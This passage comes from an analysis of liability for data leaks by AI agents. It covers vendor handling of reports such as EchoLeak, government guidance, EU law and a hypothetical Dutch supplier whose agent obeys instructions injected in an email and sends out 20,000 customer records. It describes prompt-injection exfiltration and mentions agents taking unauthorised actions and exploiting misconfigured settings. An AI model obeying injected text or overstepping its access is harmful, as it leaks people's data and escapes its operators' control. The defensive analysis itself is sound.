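If the vendor accepts the report, it repairs the flaw and may pay a reward. The flaw may also get a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security teams use to track weaknesses. EchoLeak became CVE-2025-32711. Many large vendors assign the numbers for their own products, so their view of a flaw affects whether it appears in the catalogue. Cloud companies often issued no number when customers had nothing to install, but Microsoft said in June 2024 that it would start publishing numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even in those cases.

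If the vendor calls the leak expected behaviour, the customer gets no date for a fix and probably no entry in a vulnerability catalogue, so a security team that relies on automated alerts may never hear of it. Google, in its list of known issues in Antigravity, and Cursor, in its reply to Zenity, both left users to protect themselves, at least for a time.

Once a vendor has described a risk in its documentation, it can say in a later dispute that the customer had warning. OpenAI requires its API customers to follow its documentation, so a new instruction there can change what they must do without anyone signing a new contract.

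Vendors can fairly reject some vulnerability reports. If a customer lets an agent post on a public website, the agent's ability to post there isn't a fault. A useful test is whether the attacker broke a restriction the vendor had promised to enforce, but under this test a vendor can have fewer faults by promising less. AWS, for example, withdrew its promise of complete isolation in AgentCore's Sandbox mode before it closed the leak through DNS lookups. In the meantime, customers were responsible for a leak that the earlier promise had covered.

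### Whose job official advice makes it

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats prompt injection as a risk that someone must take responsibility for, because no product can remove it. The NCSC's David C advises buyers to be wary of any supplier that claims to "stop" injection. Designers should assume that, at worst, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology.

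He also endorses a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent would therefore lose access to privileged tools while reading email from unknown senders. The rule lets the agent read untrusted content but restricts its access to private data and its ability to send data out. Few of the products described here do this automatically.

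In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, published joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Followed literally, this would rule out many of the jobs that vendors advertise. For example, an assistant that reads a finance director's mailbox regularly handles sensitive data.

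The agencies also want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, including "network egress", meaning traffic that leaves the organisation's network. They say the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Claude Code's auto mode fits this advice poorly, because a model usually decides whether an action can go ahead without a person's approval.

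ASD's ACSC and its partners also give vendors some responsibility. They address their advice on safe defaults to both vendors and operators, and say agents should stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain. They tell organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies, but don't say how a vendor and a customer should divide a loss.

The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For higher-risk uses, it recommended denying network connections by default where possible and allowing necessary ones through an allowlist or a "service-aware" proxy. Such a proxy can examine what a request does at a permitted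 destination. Anthropic's fix for Cowork did this by checking whose account would receive a file.

The newest US document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The agencies recommend a strict network allowlist where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. They also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit badly configured settings.

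The agencies ask companies to notify the government of "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. In a footnote to the document, they count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because the attacker gave the instruction. A customer whose agent leaks data this way would therefore treat the leak as an ordinary cyber security incident.

| Guidance | Private-data leg | Untrusted-content leg | Outbound leg |
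|---|---|---|---|
| David C, December 2025 | Reduce access when reading an outsider's text | Mark outside text, as a secondary measure | Restrict tools by fixed rule |
| ASD's ACSC and partners, May 2026 | No broad access to sensitive data | Filter and validate inputs | Approved tools only; a person approves risky network traffic |
| NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | Narrow, short-lived credentials | Not the main focus | Deny connections by default |
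| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Only the access a task needs | Not the main focus | Strict allowlist and monitored gateway |

All four recommend limiting access to private data and outbound communication, and none relies mainly on keeping hostile text away from the model. This agrees with Willison's preference for restricting outbound communication, though the agencies emphasize limiting access to data at least as much.

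Poireault reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP had seen attacks in which an allowlist made the attacker's work easier, because the commands the agent needed were already approved. This objection is stronger against a list of permitted commands than against a list of network destinations, because an approved command can do harm in many ways, while blocking a destination stops anything from reaching it by that route.

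Connectors make responsibility harder to assign. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes gaps that people need to close to use the protocol safely where security is critical. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* notes that, according to its own specification, MCP can't enforce consent, privacy or the safety of tools. Developers of the agent software and the servers have to do that. A customer that combines servers from several suppliers may be the only party that knows which ones are running together.

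### Which European laws reach the leaked data

Four European laws are relevant to a leak, but only the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) directly covers the disclosure of a business customer's data, and only if the data is personal.

| Law | Dates | Whether it reaches a business customer's leaked data |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Since 25 May 2018 | Yes, if the data is about identifiable people |
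| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Indirectly, through security duties |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Indirectly, if the agent is a product the act covers |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No |

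**Data protection.** Under the GDPR, the customer is usually the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. The vendor is usually the processor, which handles the data on the customer's instructions. Each must take security measures appropriate to the risk. The two companies can agree on who pays, but their contract can't remove the vendor's own duty to the people whose data it handles.

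After a leak, the vendor must tell the customer without undue delay. The customer then normally has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. People who suffer harm can claim compensation from either company, but the vendor is liable only if it broke a duty the law places on processors or went against the customer's lawful instructions. A company that pays the whole claim can recover the other's share.

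OpenAI's clause about apps may help it here, since the customer has "instructed" it to send data to the app. That argument is convincing for an ordinary query that an employee wanted to send, but much less so for one that an attacker composed, because the customer never wanted that data sent.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a leak doesn't by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. A customer that never looked at an agent's network settings would find that hard to prove. The European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, also expects controllers that buy software to assess it and switch off functions that don't suit their purpose. A customer may therefore have to justify leaving the vendor's default in place.

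**The AI Act.** The act imposes its heaviest duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must make these systems resistant to outsiders who try to change the systems' behavior by exploiting weaknesses, a description that fits prompt injection well. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that year.

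Most of the agents discussed here are general office or coding tools, so they aren't high-risk unless a customer uses them for one of the listed purposes. A customer that turns a general assistant into a system for ranking applicants may take on the provider's duties too. The act doesn't give a business a claim for compensation when its data leaks, although a breach of the act could support a claim under another law.

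From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply products with digital elements in a "secure by default configuration". This is the closest European law comes to regulating an agent's unrestricted ability to send data out. The act covers software that people install, such as a coding agent, and any remote processing the software needs to function. It generally won't cover a service that customers use only through a website. Regulators can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the customer doesn't receive the fine.

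Manufacturers must already give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability, and must tell affected users. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a vendor may have to report a leak that it had earlier called expected behaviour. But researchers' demonstrations don't count as active exploitation, so this duty would not have required Microsoft to warn customers while EchoLeak was still unpatched.

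**Product liability.** The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract. Only individuals can claim, however. They can recover for injury, for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A leak copies data without destroying it, and the directive's preamble distinguishes leaks from destruction. The preamble also says that privacy infringements and purely financial losses don't create liability on their own.

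### Who would pay for a leak through an open default

Suppose a Dutch parts supplier buys an office agent in January 2027 and connects it to the company's sales mailbox and customer database. By default, the agent's programs can contact any website. An administrator could limit them to a list of sites, and the vendor's help page explains how, but nobody at the supplier has changed the setting. The agent follows instructions injected in a stranger's email and sends out the names and addresses of 20,000 private customers, along with the supplier's confidential price list. The product is on general release, so the special terms for previews don't apply.

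The vendor would probably start with the contract and argue that the supplier chose the data, enabled the mailbox connector and agreed to supervise the agent. As with AWS's shared responsibility model, the vendor can't know which sites each customer's agent needs, and it provided and documented a working control. Government agencies had also told organisations to limit agents' network access and not to give them sensitive data. The vendor would probably conclude that if the supplier wanted the convenience of an unrestricted agent, it should also accept the risk.

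The supplier's best reply is that the vendor chose a dangerous default for everyone. The vendor knew about prompt injection and could have shipped the product with outside connections off, leaving customers to permit the sites they needed. Cloud Codex and Google Cloud's managed agents already start this way. A small supplier is also less likely than the vendor to understand how an email could change what a program does. If the vendor gives its larger customers a stricter default, as some vendors do, it will struggle to argue that a safer setting was impractical.

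The vendor would probably win under the contract, or owe at most a year's fees. The supplier's argument about the default is good, but it is weak if the supplier agreed to configure the product and the product worked as documented. National law could change the result in an extreme case, because many European courts won't let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing, and some won't allow it for gross negligence either.

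The supplier has a better case under the GDPR, though only for the 20,000 customer records. It would have to notify the Dutch regulator and would probably be held responsible first for the leak, because it was the controller and never assessed the setting. But the vendor, as a processor, has to justify its own security measures. A regulator could reasonably ask why an agent that reads email from strangers could contact any site without prior approval. If the vendor allowed this only for convenience, it should bear part of the compensation. The contract might still limit how much the supplier could recover for its own loss.

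None of the four laws would compensate the supplier for the leaked price list. The list contains no personal data, the agent isn't a high-risk system, and the new product liability rules don't protect a company's commercial information. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't apply until the following December. The supplier would have to rely on the contract or on national law, for instance by suing the attacker if anyone could identify them.

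The outcome would also depend on what the supplier could prove about the default setting. Vendors change settings and rewrite help pages, sometimes without keeping the old version public. A customer that saves a dated copy of the settings and help pages when it switches on an agent can later show what the vendor told it, although the copy would also show which warnings the customer ignored.
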